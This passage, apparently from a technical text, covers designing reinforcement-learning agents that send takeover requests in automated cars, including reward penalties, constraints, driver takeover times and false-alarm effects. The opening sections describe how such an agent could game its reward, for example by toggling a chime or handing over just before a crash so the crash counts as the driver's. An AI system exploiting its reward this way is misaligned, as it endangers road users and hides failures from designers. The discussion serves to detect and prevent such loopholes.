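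Repeated warnings suggest a flaw in how the agent is penalized. If only the first request in an episode is penalized, the agent can make more requests without penalty. If the penalty applies at every step while the chime is sounding, the agent has an incentive to switch the chime off and on again. Cone and colleagues anticipated a similar loophole. They gave their agent an extra penalty for reversing an advisory, for example from "climb" to "descend". The agent could have avoided this penalty by cancelling the advisory for one step and then issuing the opposite one, so they also penalized cancelling. In a car, it is simpler to penalize the agent once at the start of each request and prevent it from cancelling the request. A reminder to a driver who hasn't responded can have a smaller penalty of its own.

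The most dangerous failure is handing over just before a crash, which reduces the agent's penalty if crashes after the handover don't count against it. In the two-step example, suppose the driver always takes the wheel after a warning and any later crash counts as the driver's. The penalty is then c for an early warning and 0.05c on average for a late one, so the agent waits however small c is. With c at 1, an agent penalized for every crash would warn early and have 2.5 crashes per 1,000 approaches. The agent that waits has 20, all recorded as the driver's. This failure shows up as a cluster of requests in the last second or two before impact, together with a crash rate that is much higher when it includes crashes after the handover.

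An agent may behave oddly because of the penalties or because training produced a poor policy, as when an agent trained at Delft performed worse than a decision tree. Comparing the total reward for what the agent did with the total for what it should have done can show which is the cause. If the bad behaviour scores higher, the reward is at fault, and if it scores lower, training failed to find the better policy.

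### Paying for warnings and paying for interventions

Without the "takeover cost" in *HAIM-DRL*, the driving agent could come to rely on its human mentor. It might drift towards the edge of the road, for example, because the mentor would always steer it back. The cost is

1 − (a · m) / (‖a‖ ‖m‖)

where a is the agent's combination of steering and acceleration and m is the mentor's. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions, so the cost is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they are opposite. Because only the direction counts, an agent that brakes gently when the mentor brakes hard pays nothing. Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024), in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, keep a mechanism for reducing interventions in a later system that also draws on traffic models.

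Giving this cost more weight encourages the agent to drive in a way that needs fewer interventions. Raising the warning penalty only makes the agent less likely to issue a warning and doesn't change how the car drives.

Using the takeover penalty in a warning agent would be a mistake. If the agent were penalized whenever the driver took the wheel, it would be penalized more for a warning that worked than for one the driver ignored. It would also be penalized when an attentive driver intervened without any request. The warning penalty should apply when the agent issues the request, whatever the driver does next.

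### Choosing rates instead of weights

When an agent behaves badly, designers usually change the reward weights and train it again. Knox and colleagues asked the teams behind ten studies of driving agents how they had designed their rewards, and all eight teams that answered had used trial and error. The resulting rewards were poor guides to safety. Knox and colleagues could calculate total rewards for nine of the ten studies, and in seven of those, a trip that ended in a crash halfway scored higher than leaving the car parked. None of the nine required the car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, though one of the studies used a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

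Cone and colleagues replaced manual tuning with a search. They fixed the collision penalty at −1 and let the penalties for alerting, reversing and cancelling vary between −1 and 0. For each combination, they trained an agent and measured its behaviour in simulated encounters based on real radar records. An optimiser used the results to pick the next combination. The targets were a near collision in about 1 encounter in 1,000, an alert in 19 per cent and a reversal in 0.3 per cent. The search is slow because each combination needs its own training run, but people can debate an alert rate far more easily than a penalty of −0.03. Measuring the agent on realistic encounters can also compensate for training it on too many dangerous ones.

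A constraint can do this within a single training run. The designer might ask for as few warnings as possible with at most 10 crashes per 1,000 approaches. The agent pays 1 for each warning and λ for each crash, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty that changes during training. After each batch of episodes, the program updates it:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (crash rate − limit))

Here η sets the size of the adjustment to λ. λ rises when crashes exceed the limit, which makes the agent more cautious, and falls when crashes are below it.

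In the two-step example, the agent warns early once λ passes about 54. Suppose λ starts at 10. The agent waits, 20 approaches in 1,000 end in a crash, and λ rises. Once λ passes 54, early warnings reduce the crash rate to 2.5 per 1,000, and λ falls again. Training can go back and forth like this indefinitely. To have exactly 10 crashes per 1,000, the agent would have to warn early in 57 per cent of approaches, chosen at random. The training record may meet the limit on average while the saved policy has twice the permitted crashes, so the designer should check the saved policy itself.

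With a cap on false alarms per hour, C stays fixed and the warning penalty changes. The cap applies to the average over the simulated roads, so a driver whose commute passes roadworks every few kilometres could hear far more false alarms per hour than the cap, while a driver on a quiet motorway hears hardly any.

A limit on crashes is harder to enforce when crashes are rare. If the limit is 1 in 100,000 approaches and each batch contains 10,000, about 90 per cent of batches will contain no crash even when the policy is exactly at the limit, so the multiplier will drift down most of the time and jump after each crash. Huang and colleagues warn that constrained methods can fail when data are scarce or the model is inaccurate, and both are likely for a warning agent.

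*HAIM-DRL* reports some results for constrained driving agents, though these agents steer the car and do not issue warnings. Its comparison uses two standard learning algorithms, SAC and PPO, each in one version with a hand-shaped reward and another with a Lagrange multiplier.

| Agent | Collisions during training | Collisions per test episode | Share of test trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, shaped reward | 2,780 | 0.87 | 83% |
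| SAC, Lagrange multiplier | 1,980 | 0.78 | 71% |
| PPO, shaped reward | 27,510 | 4.12 | 67% |
| PPO, Lagrange multiplier | 15,460 | 3.28 | 52% |

The constrained agents collided less often in training, but they completed fewer test trips. The small difference in SAC's test collisions means little because the results varied so much between runs. Both constrained agents still had thousands of collisions while learning, so a constraint does not make it safe to train on a road.

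### Plotting the whole trade-off

A fixed ratio or a single limit gives the designer one policy and little idea of what a slightly different choice would have produced. The designer can instead find many policies and plot their crash rates against their false alarms. The best ones form a Pareto front, where any policy that does better on one measure does worse on the other. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014) was an early application of this idea to switching control between an operator and a machine, with an explicit penalty for the operator's effort.

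Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021), in *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*, kept nuisance, risk and progress along the route as separate measures when designing alerts for a Level 3 lane-keeping system. The alerts are meant to keep the driver attentive so that a later takeover request will work. Three levels of attentiveness, two kinds of alert and two speeds gave about 10¹⁴ possible controllers. A search program on a desktop computer closely approximated the Pareto front for a four-hour drive in under 100 seconds. The controllers came from a probabilistic model, with no reinforcement learning, and the researchers describe the work as in progress. The model needs estimates of how quickly drivers lose and regain attention, which they say are much harder to determine than its other timings.

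Drawing the curve by training an agent at many values of c can miss useful policies. In the two-step example, suppose a further policy gives 600 false alarms and 12 crashes per 1,000 approaches. It has fewer crashes than waiting and fewer false alarms than warning early, so a designer might well prefer it. But no value of c will lead to it, because randomly mixing the other two policies to give the same 600 false alarms would result in only about 9 crashes. A designer who doesn't want a car that warns at random has to search for such a policy directly, which Calinescu and colleagues' method can do.

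A better system can also reduce both false alarms and missed hazards. TCAS, which ACAS X was designed to replace, follows hand-written rules, and Katz and colleagues report that it was hard to predict how changing those rules would affect collision risk and alert rates. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes ACAS X as promising both a lower collision risk and fewer unnecessary alerts. If a takeover system has many false alarms and many missed hazards, changing the ratio of C to c will only reduce one by increasing the other. Reducing both requires better evidence about the road or a better policy.

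### Who should set the ratio

Knox and colleagues suggest testing a reward by working out what risk of a crash would be as bad as some certain outcome. This test works well for warnings. With c at 1 and C at 1,000, a certain warning is as bad as a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash, so the designer would accept up to 1,000 warnings to prevent one crash. People who have never heard of reinforcement learning can say whether they agree with that trade-off.

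Knox and colleagues also consider expressing every outcome in money. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation set the value of a statistical life, which is used to price small changes in the risk of death, at $11.6 million. As an invented example, suppose that 2 per cent of these crashes kill one person and that a false alarm annoys a driver as much as losing a dollar. Counting only deaths, C is then $232,000. With the earlier values of h₀ and h₁ and r = 0, the threshold is about 1 in 160,000, and the agent would warn almost all the time.

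That result is a reason to examine the cost of a false alarm more closely. If one in 100,000 needless takeovers causes a crash, the crash risk adds $2.32 to the cost of each false alarm, more than twice the cost of the annoyance. False alarms may also weaken the driver's response to later warnings, but that effect belongs in the driver model as a higher h₁, not in c. Measuring what happens after needless takeovers is therefore likely to improve the ratio more than asking drivers how irritating they find the chime.

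The driver puts up with the false alarms, but passengers, other road users and roadworkers share the risk of a crash. A manufacturer has a commercial reason to favour fewer warnings, since customers will notice frequent false alarms long before they experience a missed hazard. Letting each driver choose the ratio of the penalties would give no say to the people outside the car. It would be sensible for a regulator to limit the probability of a crash and let drivers choose among the policies that meet the limit, perhaps according to whether they prefer an early or a late chime.

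A regulator would need more than the two penalties to check such a system. At ten decisions a second, lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 makes a crash six seconds away count about 1/300 as much, even if c and C remain as the manufacturer reported them. Of the ten studies that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only one had fully published its reward, discount factor, time step and rule for ending an episode.

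## Estimating how quickly and how well a driver takes over

The warning threshold depends on h₁, the probability that a hazard ends in a crash despite a warning. The examples so far used an invented value of 0.2. If h₁ were 0.8, with the other values unchanged (C = 1,000, c = 1, h₀ = 0.9 and r = 0), a warning would prevent far fewer crashes and the threshold would rise from 1/700 to 1/100. To estimate h₁, a designer has to know how long drivers take to regain control and how well they then drive.

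### A quick takeover can still end in a crash

*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* describes a simulator run in which an automated car travelling at 100 km/h sent a takeover request 8 seconds before roadworks that blocked its lane. The driver braked about 1 second later, taking control with 190 metres to go. This was an excellent response judged by takeover time alone, but after slowing down, the driver moved towards the next lane and collided with a car coming up from behind, 9.4 seconds after taking over.

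In a doctoral dissertation at Delft, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang (2026) found that drivers who were more aware of their surroundings were quicker to make reflexive responses, such as pressing the button that switches off the automation. The quality of the takeover depended more on "spare capacity", or how far a driver's sense of their own ability exceeds the demands of the task. Adding spare capacity to a model based only on the drivers' characteristics cut its error in predicting their hardest braking by 13 per cent, compared with 3 per cent when awareness was added instead.

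A warning agent could not use those measurements directly, because it has to decide before they are available. Liang measured spare capacity with a questionnaire after each takeover and with the driver's glances at the mirrors during it.

### How long drivers take

A meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues (2019) covers 520 takeover cases from earlier research. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* reports that the mean takeover times in the meta-analysis range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. The distribution has a long tail of slow times.

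Road tests give lower figures. Favarò and colleagues (2019) analysed 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, and the review's average from their data is 1.14 seconds. The test drivers were presumably watching the road, which may explain the difference.

The effect of a secondary task depends on the task. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), which the review tabulates, a phone conversation added between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds to younger drivers' takeover times, while going from light to heavy traffic added about 0.9 seconds. When Li and colleagues (2018) had people read, mean takeover times were 3.61 seconds for younger drivers and 4.33 seconds for older ones. These drivers were also in less of a hurry than those in the earlier study, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Körber and colleagues found no significant effect of age. In nearly all of these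 conditions the standard deviation was about a second or more, so differences between individuals matter at least as much as what they were doing.

Zhang and colleagues found that drivers given longer time budgets generally take over more slowly but drive better afterward. Wu and colleagues (2024) tested budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds and measured mean takeover times of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. Sun and colleagues, who built the driver model described below, cite an estimate that each extra second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the takeover time. A driver who gets 4 more seconds would therefore use about 1 of them before acting and have the other 3 left. Because drivers generally take over faster when they have less time, rewarding an agent for short takeover times would teach it to warn late.

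### The takeover buffer

The time left after the driver has regained control is the takeover buffer:

takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time

If the car sends a request 7 seconds before the roadworks and the driver needs 4 seconds to take over, the buffer is 3 seconds, and the driver uses 2 of those to steer clear. A designer can also predict the takeover time, choose a buffer and add the two to get an adaptive time budget.

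The review estimated how large the buffer should be by subtracting typical takeover times from the budgets that ten experiments recommended, and got an average of 6 seconds. That average is somewhat suspect because it partly reflects which budgets the researchers chose to test. In eight of the ten experiments, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. The review also proposes that outcomes improve as the budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly get worse, partly because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. It presents this curve as a hypothesis and calls for experiments to measure it.

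Liang's own experiment put 57 drivers in a simulator on a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h. Two crashed vehicles blocked the lane, and the car issued a takeover request 7 seconds before reaching them. Each driver went through nine versions, combining three levels of traffic (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) with three levels of a memory game. Takeover time ended when the driver turned the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed a pedal by more than 10 per cent.

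Nobody crashed, but in heavier traffic drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and felt more at risk. The memory game also made drivers feel more at risk and brought them closer to a collision, but it didn't significantly change how hard they braked or steered. Drivers with buffers of 5 to 6 seconds did best overall, with the highest satisfaction and hardly any sense of danger.

The time budget was always 7 seconds, so a driver with a buffer of 5.5 seconds was one who took over in 1.5 seconds. The result may only mean that people who respond quickly also drive well afterwards, or that an empty road makes both easier. It therefore doesn't show that every driver should get a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds. To find out whether a longer buffer helps slow drivers, researchers would have to give them more time and measure how well they drive after taking over.

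Liang used the experiment to derive an adaptive rule that adds a preferred buffer to the predicted takeover time. After each run, drivers said how many seconds more or less they would have liked. The comparison between this rule and the fixed 7 seconds measures which is closer to those preferences. That is a reasonable test of comfort, but it doesn't show that the rule would prevent crashes.

An adaptive budget also requires the car to detect hazards far enough ahead. With a 4-second takeover time and a 5.5-second buffer, the car has to issue the request 9.5 seconds ahead, which is 285 metres at 30 metres a second. In the roadworks example, the cameras can't distinguish a blocked lane from an open one until 210 metres, so issuing the request that early would cause more false alarms. Liang limits the idea to situations the car can detect well in advance and leaves sudden obstacles to automatic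 fallbacks.

Predicting the takeover time is another weak point. DeepTake, a neural network that Pakdamanian and colleagues published in 2021, used several kinds of data about the driver and the car to sort takeover times into under 3 seconds, 3 to 7 seconds and over 7 seconds. Liang gives its accuracy as 93 per cent, but the groups are too wide to show how much time a driver will have to spare. If drivers have 7 seconds to take over, the middle group includes some with almost 4 seconds to spare and some with none. Liang's best model predicts the time itself and is off by 0.88 seconds on average, even when it uses measurements taken during and after the takeover.

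A learning agent doesn't need a formula for the buffer. If its simulator correctly models what drivers do with the time they have left, the agent will learn how large a buffer to allow, and the size will depend on the penalties. Modeling the driver correctly is the difficult part.

### A simulated driver with human limits

Sun and colleagues use reinforcement learning to build such a driver. The agent plays the driver after the takeover, so it steers, accelerates and brakes but never decides whether to send a takeover request. It differs from an ordinary driving agent in having three human limits.

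The first is that it misjudges distances. At each step the model adds random noise to the distance of every other vehicle. With x for the true distance, the standard deviation of the noise is

σ(x) = min(√(σ₀² + (kx)²), σ_max)

where σ₀ is the noise at close range, σ_max is its upper limit, and k makes the noise reach that limit at 150 metres. With σ₀ at 0.5 metres and σ_max at 5, the typical error is about 1.1 metres for a car 30 metres away and 5 metres for one 150 metres away. The simulated driver doesn't act on each noisy glance separately. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements over time, merges them into a running estimate and gives more weight to the more reliable ones.

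The model also includes people's tendency to react strongly to objects that grow rapidly in their field of view, known as looming aversion. While the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead, the agent receives a reward of

−w × tanh(1/τ)

at every step, where τ is the estimated number of seconds until the two meet and w is the strength of the aversion, from 0 to 10. (The paper calls it c, which is the warning penalty here.) The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. With w at 5, the penalty is about 1.0 when τ is 5 seconds and 2.3 when it is 2 seconds. The agent pays this ten times a second, whereas a crash costs it 8 once, along with the 100 it would have earned for reaching its destination. A strongly averse driver will therefore brake hard for whatever is straight ahead. These numbers are part of a description of how people drive, so a designer shouldn't borrow the 8 as a value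 for C.

Finally, the model delays each of the driver's steering or pedal commands by d steps of 0.1 seconds, where d ranges from 0 to 20. At 100 km/h, the car travels another 28 metres during a 1-second delay.

Sun and colleagues trained the agent on simulated straight motorways with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. The agent first learned to drive without the limits for 50 million steps, then with them for another 50 million. The neural network receives σ₀, σ_max, w and d as inputs, so a single network can imitate a driver who sees well but reacts slowly, or a nervous one who judges distance poorly.

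A particle filter estimates the four quantities for the current driver while the car is moving. It keeps 20 guesses, called particles, each with its own set of values. At every step it shifts each guess slightly at random, because the driver may have changed. It then uses each guess to simulate the drive from where the car was half a second ago to the present, and compares the result with what the car did. Guesses that match well gain weight. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, the filter drops the poor ones and copies the good ones.

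In an invented example, the program has only two guesses for the driver's delay, 0.2 seconds and 1.2 seconds, with equal weight. The driver has taken over but hasn't touched the controls for half a second. If this is four times as likely for a driver with the longer delay, the weights become 0.2 for the shorter delay and 0.8 for the longer one, and the estimated delay is 1 second. The program uses the updated estimates to simulate the next 3 seconds and flags a collision if the simulated car hits something.

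Half a second of driving is little evidence for estimating four quantities, especially when one is a delay that can last 2 seconds. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the length of this window needs further testing. They also checked the estimates against eye-tracking data. On average, more than 75 per cent of the periods in which the model inferred unusually noisy perception overlapped with unusual eye movements. That is weaker support than it appears, because many matches would have occurred by chance. Any overlap counted as a match, and the criteria for unusual eye movements were broad enough to cover at least a third of the recording.

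### Early warnings in 200 collisions

Sun and colleagues tested the model with 41 people aged 20 to 35, who sat in a full-size car cockpit surrounded by a projected motorway. Each made 32 takeovers at roadworks, with time budgets of 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds, while watching the road, watching a video, playing a phone game or reading. The researchers then replayed 200 takeovers that had ended in a collision to see how early the model and two comparison methods would have flagged it. One comparison method assumed that every vehicle would keep its speed and direction. The other was plain PPO, a simulated driver without the human limits.

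| Method | Flagged at least 0.5 s before | At least 1 s before | At least 2 s before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver model with updating | 89.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
| Plain PPO | 41.5% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Constant velocity | 22.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |

The large improvement suggests that a driver's limits are worth modelling. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of having limits from the benefit of updating them, since neither alternative had fixed limits.

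A more serious gap is that all 200 takeovers ended in a collision, and Sun and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. A program that flagged a collision at every step would have scored 100 per cent in every column. The 200 were about 57 per cent of all collisions, so about 349 of the 1,312 takeovers ended in a collision and some 963 ended safely. If the model wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the safe ones (an invented figure), it would give 289 false alarms alongside roughly 312 correct warnings. The scoring rule can also count early mistakes as successes, because it accepts any first flag raised at least half a second before the crash. A flag 8 seconds ahead would count even though the model predicts only the next 3.

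These warnings come too late to replace a takeover request, but a second or two is enough for the car to brake or block a dangerous lane change. Sun and colleagues suggest this kind of help. In the run that ended with a collision 9.4 seconds after the takeover, the model predicted the collision 2.6 seconds before it happened.

The model could still help a warning agent estimate h₁ if a simulator started it with different amounts of time left and counted the crashes. It would need a separate model of the takeover time, because it doesn't represent the driver hearing the request and putting down a book. It would also need checking in more than one setting. About 27 per cent of the takeovers in this experiment ended in a collision, and none did in Liang's. The traffic, time budgets and drivers all differed, so a value of h₁ from either experiment may be badly wrong for another road.

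### When the simulated driver is too fast or too uniform

An agent trained in a simulator learns to time its requests to suit the simulated drivers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that out of 100 real drivers, 50 take over in 3 seconds, 30 in 4, 15 in 6 and 5 in 8. The average is 4 seconds. Each driver then needs another 2 seconds to steer clear. The table shows how many of these drivers would be too late, depending on when the car sends the request.

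| Request sent | Simulated drivers who always take 3 s | Simulated drivers who always take 4 s | Real drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s ahead (300 m) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 s ahead (240 m) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 s ahead (180 m) | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 s ahead (150 m) | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 4 s ahead (120 m) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Waiting gives the agent better evidence about the road, so it will wait as long as its simulated drivers allow. If they always take 3 seconds, it learns to send the request 5 seconds ahead, and half of the real drivers are too late. If they always take 4 seconds, which matches the real average, 20% of real drivers are still too late. The simulation shows no late takeovers in either case.

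Training on drivers whose takeover times vary too little also makes the agent withhold useful requests. Suppose a hazard appears only 5 seconds ahead. An agent trained on drivers who always take 4 seconds has learned that a request at this point never works, so it issues none to avoid the warning penalty, even though half of real drivers would have responded in time.

Drawing takeover times from a realistic distribution fixes much of this, but the distribution has to depend on what the agent does. If the times come from an experiment with 7-second budgets and the agent sends its requests 12 seconds ahead, real drivers would take perhaps 1 to 1.5 seconds longer than the simulated ones. The simulator would then overstate the benefit of the early request.

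Slow responses and poor driving may also be correlated. If 20 per cent of drivers respond slowly and 20 per cent drive badly after taking over, a simulator that draws the two independently will give 4 per cent of drivers both problems. If the same drivers have both problems, the true figure is 20 per cent, and these drivers are the most likely to crash after a late request.

Differences between drivers also have to last for a whole takeover. Sun and colleagues redraw their four quantities every half second during training, which teaches the network to handle any combination. However, reusing those episodes to represent a population of drivers would make the drivers misleadingly uniform. A 5-second episode has ten draws of the delay, each between 0 and 2 seconds, and their average is close to 1 second in nearly every episode, so almost no simulated driver would be slow throughout. To include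 consistently slow drivers, the simulator should draw a typical delay for each driver and vary it only moderately during the takeover.

Even a careful driver model will be wrong in ways its designer hasn't noticed, and an agent trained on it may learn to depend on those errors. A designer can check for this by running the finished policy with drivers it didn't train on, such as ones who take a second longer to take over. In the table, that extra second would raise the share of real drivers who are late for a request sent 6 seconds ahead from 20% to 50%.

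## Counting false alarms and their effect on drivers

The simulated drivers described so far respond to every request as if it were their first. Real drivers remember earlier requests, and if most were needless, they may respond slowly to the next one or ignore it. The size of this effect depends partly on the number of false alarms per real hazard, which can be very high even when the detector is accurate.

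### Why most warnings can be false

Suppose a car meets one hazard in every 100 hours of automated driving, and its warning system decides once a second whether to send a request. That makes 360,000 decisions per hazard. If the system wrongly sends a request in 0.1 per cent of them, the driver hears 360 false alarms per hazard, or one every 17 minutes. Even if the system detects 99 per cent of hazards, the share of requests that are justified is only

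0.99 / (0.99 + 360) ≈ 0.27%

These numbers are invented, but the argument is old. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) applied it to collision warnings in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. They argued that because collisions are so rare, only a small proportion of alarms will signal a real one, even if the system has a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate.

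In the roadworks example, 27 of the 34 requests at 210 metres were justified, although the cameras mistook 10 per cent of open lanes for blocked ones. Most requests were justified because the car made a decision only after passing a roadworks sign, and roadworks blocked the lane after 30 per cent of the signs. A designer can therefore reduce false alarms by having the system consider a request only where a sign, a map or another car's report indicates a possible hazard. This doesn't help when a load falls from a truck on a stretch of road without any such indication.

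The calculation counts 360 wrong decisions as 360 separate alarms. That is reasonable if errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one second doesn't make one in the next second more likely. But real errors tend to persist, because a shadow that looks like an obstacle now will probably still look like one a second later. If each mistake lasts ten seconds and the system merges consecutive alarms into one request, the driver hears 36 false alarms per hazard, and 2.7 per cent of requests are justified. If errors were independent, merging would barely change the count, since only about one false alarm in 1,000 would directly follow another.

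Assuming that errors are independent can also make a detector look much better than it is. If the system had to detect a hazard in two consecutive seconds before sending a request, independent errors would produce only 0.36 false alarms per hazard instead of 360. If errors lasted ten seconds, this requirement would remove hardly any false alarms. Similarly, ten independent attempts to detect a hazard, each with a 37 per cent chance of success, would catch 99 per cent of hazards, but if low sun dazzles the camera for the whole approach, ten attempts may be little better than one. Counting requests per hour and detected hazards directly is safer than calculating them from the error rate of a single decision.

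*The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) cites a US field test in which 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles with a collision warning system switched on. The system gave about one warning per 100 miles, and its false alarm rate was 0.45 per 100 miles. At 108 km/h, the invented system would give 5.4 false alarms per 100 miles before merging and 0.54 after, which is close to the rate in the field test.

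Keeping the rate that low may be harder for a takeover system, because it has to warn earlier. Jones's *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* gives two reasons why earlier alerts are more often unnecessary: the sensors may have detected a hazard that doesn't exist, or a real hazard may have gone away by the time the car arrives. Better sensors would help only with the first problem.

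### Compliance and reliance

Lees and Lee distinguish compliance from reliance. Compliance is a driver's willingness to respond to a warning. Reliance is the willingness to depend on the system to give one, which lets the driver relax while it is silent. False alarms mainly give drivers a reason not to comply, and missed hazards give them a reason not to rely on the system. A driver who has heard dozens of false alarms may ignore the next warning but still read a book while the system is silent.

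Drivers get far more evidence about false alarms than about missed hazards. In the invented example without merging, a driver hears a false alarm every 17 minutes but experiences a missed hazard once every 10,000 hours, or every 27 years at an hour of driving a day. If the detection rate fell from 99 to 90 per cent, the driver would experience a missed hazard once every three years or slightly less. Few drivers could tell from their own experience which of these two systems they had, so they may rely on the worse one just as much.

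Low compliance is more dangerous in a Level 3 car than in a manually driven one because the driver is supposed to rely on the system. Someone who ignores a collision warning while driving may still see the car ahead braking, but someone who ignores a takeover request while reading probably won't.

### Alarms with and without a visible cause

Drivers respond differently to different kinds of needless alarms. Lees and Lee had 64 people drive a simulator manually to test a tone that warned of possible collisions. During the 27-minute drive, everyone met 5 real dangers and 12 harmless events, such as a car adjusting its position in a parking space. One group of 16 had no warning system, and a second group received alarms only for the real dangers. The third also received what the researchers call an unnecessary alarm at each harmless event. The fourth received its 12 extra alarms 100 metres before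 or after the harmless events, so that they seemed random. Half of each group also had to search for phrases on a touch screen.

In both of the last two groups, 71 per cent of alarms were needless, but the drivers reacted very differently.

| | Needless alarms with a visible cause | Needless alarms without one |
|---|---|---|
| Braked after a needless alarm | 82% | 35% |
| Average drop in speed | 3.35 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
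| Trust in the system, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

The group with a perfectly accurate system rated their trust in it at 3.3. Drivers may well brake for a parking car even without an alarm, which explains part of the difference in the first row. But drivers who got unnecessary alarms braked more often at the harmless events than the groups that faced the same events without an alarm.

The effect carried over to real dangers, where drivers who had received unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group. Drivers who had received random alarms slowed down less and swerved more, much like those with no warning system. Lees and Lee think these drivers waited to react until they had seen the danger for themselves, and cite similar suggestions in earlier work, including *Alarm mistrust in automobiles* (Bliss and Acton, 2003). A person who is reading would need longer to check, because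 they would first have to look up and find the hazard.

Lees and Lee recommend that designers work harder to eliminate random alarms than understandable ones. In a takeover system, a driver could understand a request triggered by roadworks that turn out to be on the shoulder, but not one triggered by a shadow. Designers can distinguish the two in a simulator, so they could give the second a larger penalty. The experiment doesn't show how much larger the penalty should be, because its drivers were watching the road when the alarm sounded, whereas a Level 3 driver may look up too late to see what caused it. Naming the cause in the request, as in "roadworks ahead", might help, although Lees and Lee warn that even understandable alarms may come to annoy drivers over a longer period.

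Some evidence suggests that needless alarms can keep drivers ready. Among drivers without the touch-screen task, those with the perfectly accurate system were slower to release the accelerator at most of the real dangers than those who received unnecessary alarms or had no system. The drivers with the accurate system may have been waiting for the alarm. This is weak evidence for sending extra takeover requests, because each subgroup had only 8 drivers and the experiment included no missed hazards, which would have been the best test of over-reliance. Drivers with the touch-screen task released the accelerator sooner with any of the three warning systems than with none, so even an untrustworthy alarm gave some help to drivers who were looking away.

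### False takeover requests

Naujoks, Mai and Neukum (2014), in *The Effect of Urgency of Take-Over Requests During Highly Automated Driving*, expect false requests to make drivers respond less effectively and become less willing to use the automation. The second effect could matter a great deal to a manufacturer, because drivers who are tired of takeover requests may stop using automated driving, whereas they could switch off a tiresome collision warning and carry on driving.

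In *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues (2022) tested false takeover requests in a simulated Level 3 car. They analysed data from 59 students, who played Tetris while the car drove and faced eight takeover situations. For one group, all eight requests were justified. For another, four of the eight were false alarms, and for a third, the car failed to detect four of the eight hazards. Participants rated their trust in the car from 0 to 10 about every 25 seconds. Average trust was 7.97 with only justified requests, 7.70 with false alarms and 5.60 with missed hazards. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant.

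This is the most direct evidence here that drivers tolerate false takeover requests, but it covers only a mild case. Half of the requests in the false-alarm group were justified, compared with 0.27 per cent in the base-rate example. The researchers had also told these participants that false alarms could occur, which may have softened their reaction. The study compared the groups' trust but not how quickly or how well participants took over. The ratings also don't show that missed hazards damage trust more than false alarms over the life of a car, because each participant experienced four failures of one kind or the other, whereas the invented system produces 36,000 false alarms for every missed hazard.

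Genuine takeover requests need not reduce trust for long. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Hergeth and colleagues in which the first request sharply reduced drivers' trust, but trust then rose from the first request to the eighth. A driver who has never received a request may therefore react worse than one who has had a few. Practice requests announced in advance would give drivers the same experience without misleading them, so this finding isn't a reason to add false alarms.

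A takeover request that is harder to ignore is also more annoying when it is false. Naujoks and colleagues compared a flashing symbol alone with the same symbol plus a tone, using 16 drivers who were reading magazine articles while the car drove itself at 50 km/h. The drivers put their hands on the wheel after 2.29 seconds on average with the tone and 6.19 seconds without it. The medians were almost the same, at 1.99 and 2.04 seconds, so the tone mostly helped by preventing very slow responses. The slowest 5 per cent of responses took about 5.6 seconds or more with the tone and about 21 seconds or more without it. A designer who removed the tone to make false alarms less irritating would lose that benefit, and would not see the loss in the typical response time.

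### Pre-alerts

A pre-alert avoids some of this conflict, since it only has to make the driver look up. In *Priming Drivers before Handover in Semi-Autonomous Cars*, van der Heiden, Iqbal and Janssen (2017) tested two kinds with 24 drivers in a simulator. One was a burst of beeps 20, 10 and 1 second before the final warning. The other was a series of beeps that sped up over the 20 seconds. In every condition, including one without a pre-alert, a voice announced the handover 1 second before it happened. Each driver had 12 handovers, half of them while transcribing a video or entering events in a calendar on a phone.

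| | No pre-alert | Repeated bursts | Quickening beeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the road in the last 20 seconds, with the phone task | 23% | 49% | 54% |
| First response later than 0.6 s after handover (of 48) | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Unsafe handovers (of 96) | 13 | 13 | 8 |

Drivers who heard the quickening beeps also stopped using the phone twice as quickly as those without a pre-alert. The effect on safety is less clear. Repeated bursts produced as many unsafe handovers as no pre-alert, and the fall from 13 to 8 with the quickening beeps could easily be chance. The comparison also favours pre-alerts, because drivers without one had only a second's notice. A Level 3 car gives its driver several seconds anyway, so some of the benefit may come from warning earlier rather than in two stages.

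Given these results, the earlier roadworks example looks optimistic, because its best case assumed that every driver would keep watching the road after the pre-alert. In the experiment, drivers with a phone task looked at the road for only about half of the 20 seconds.

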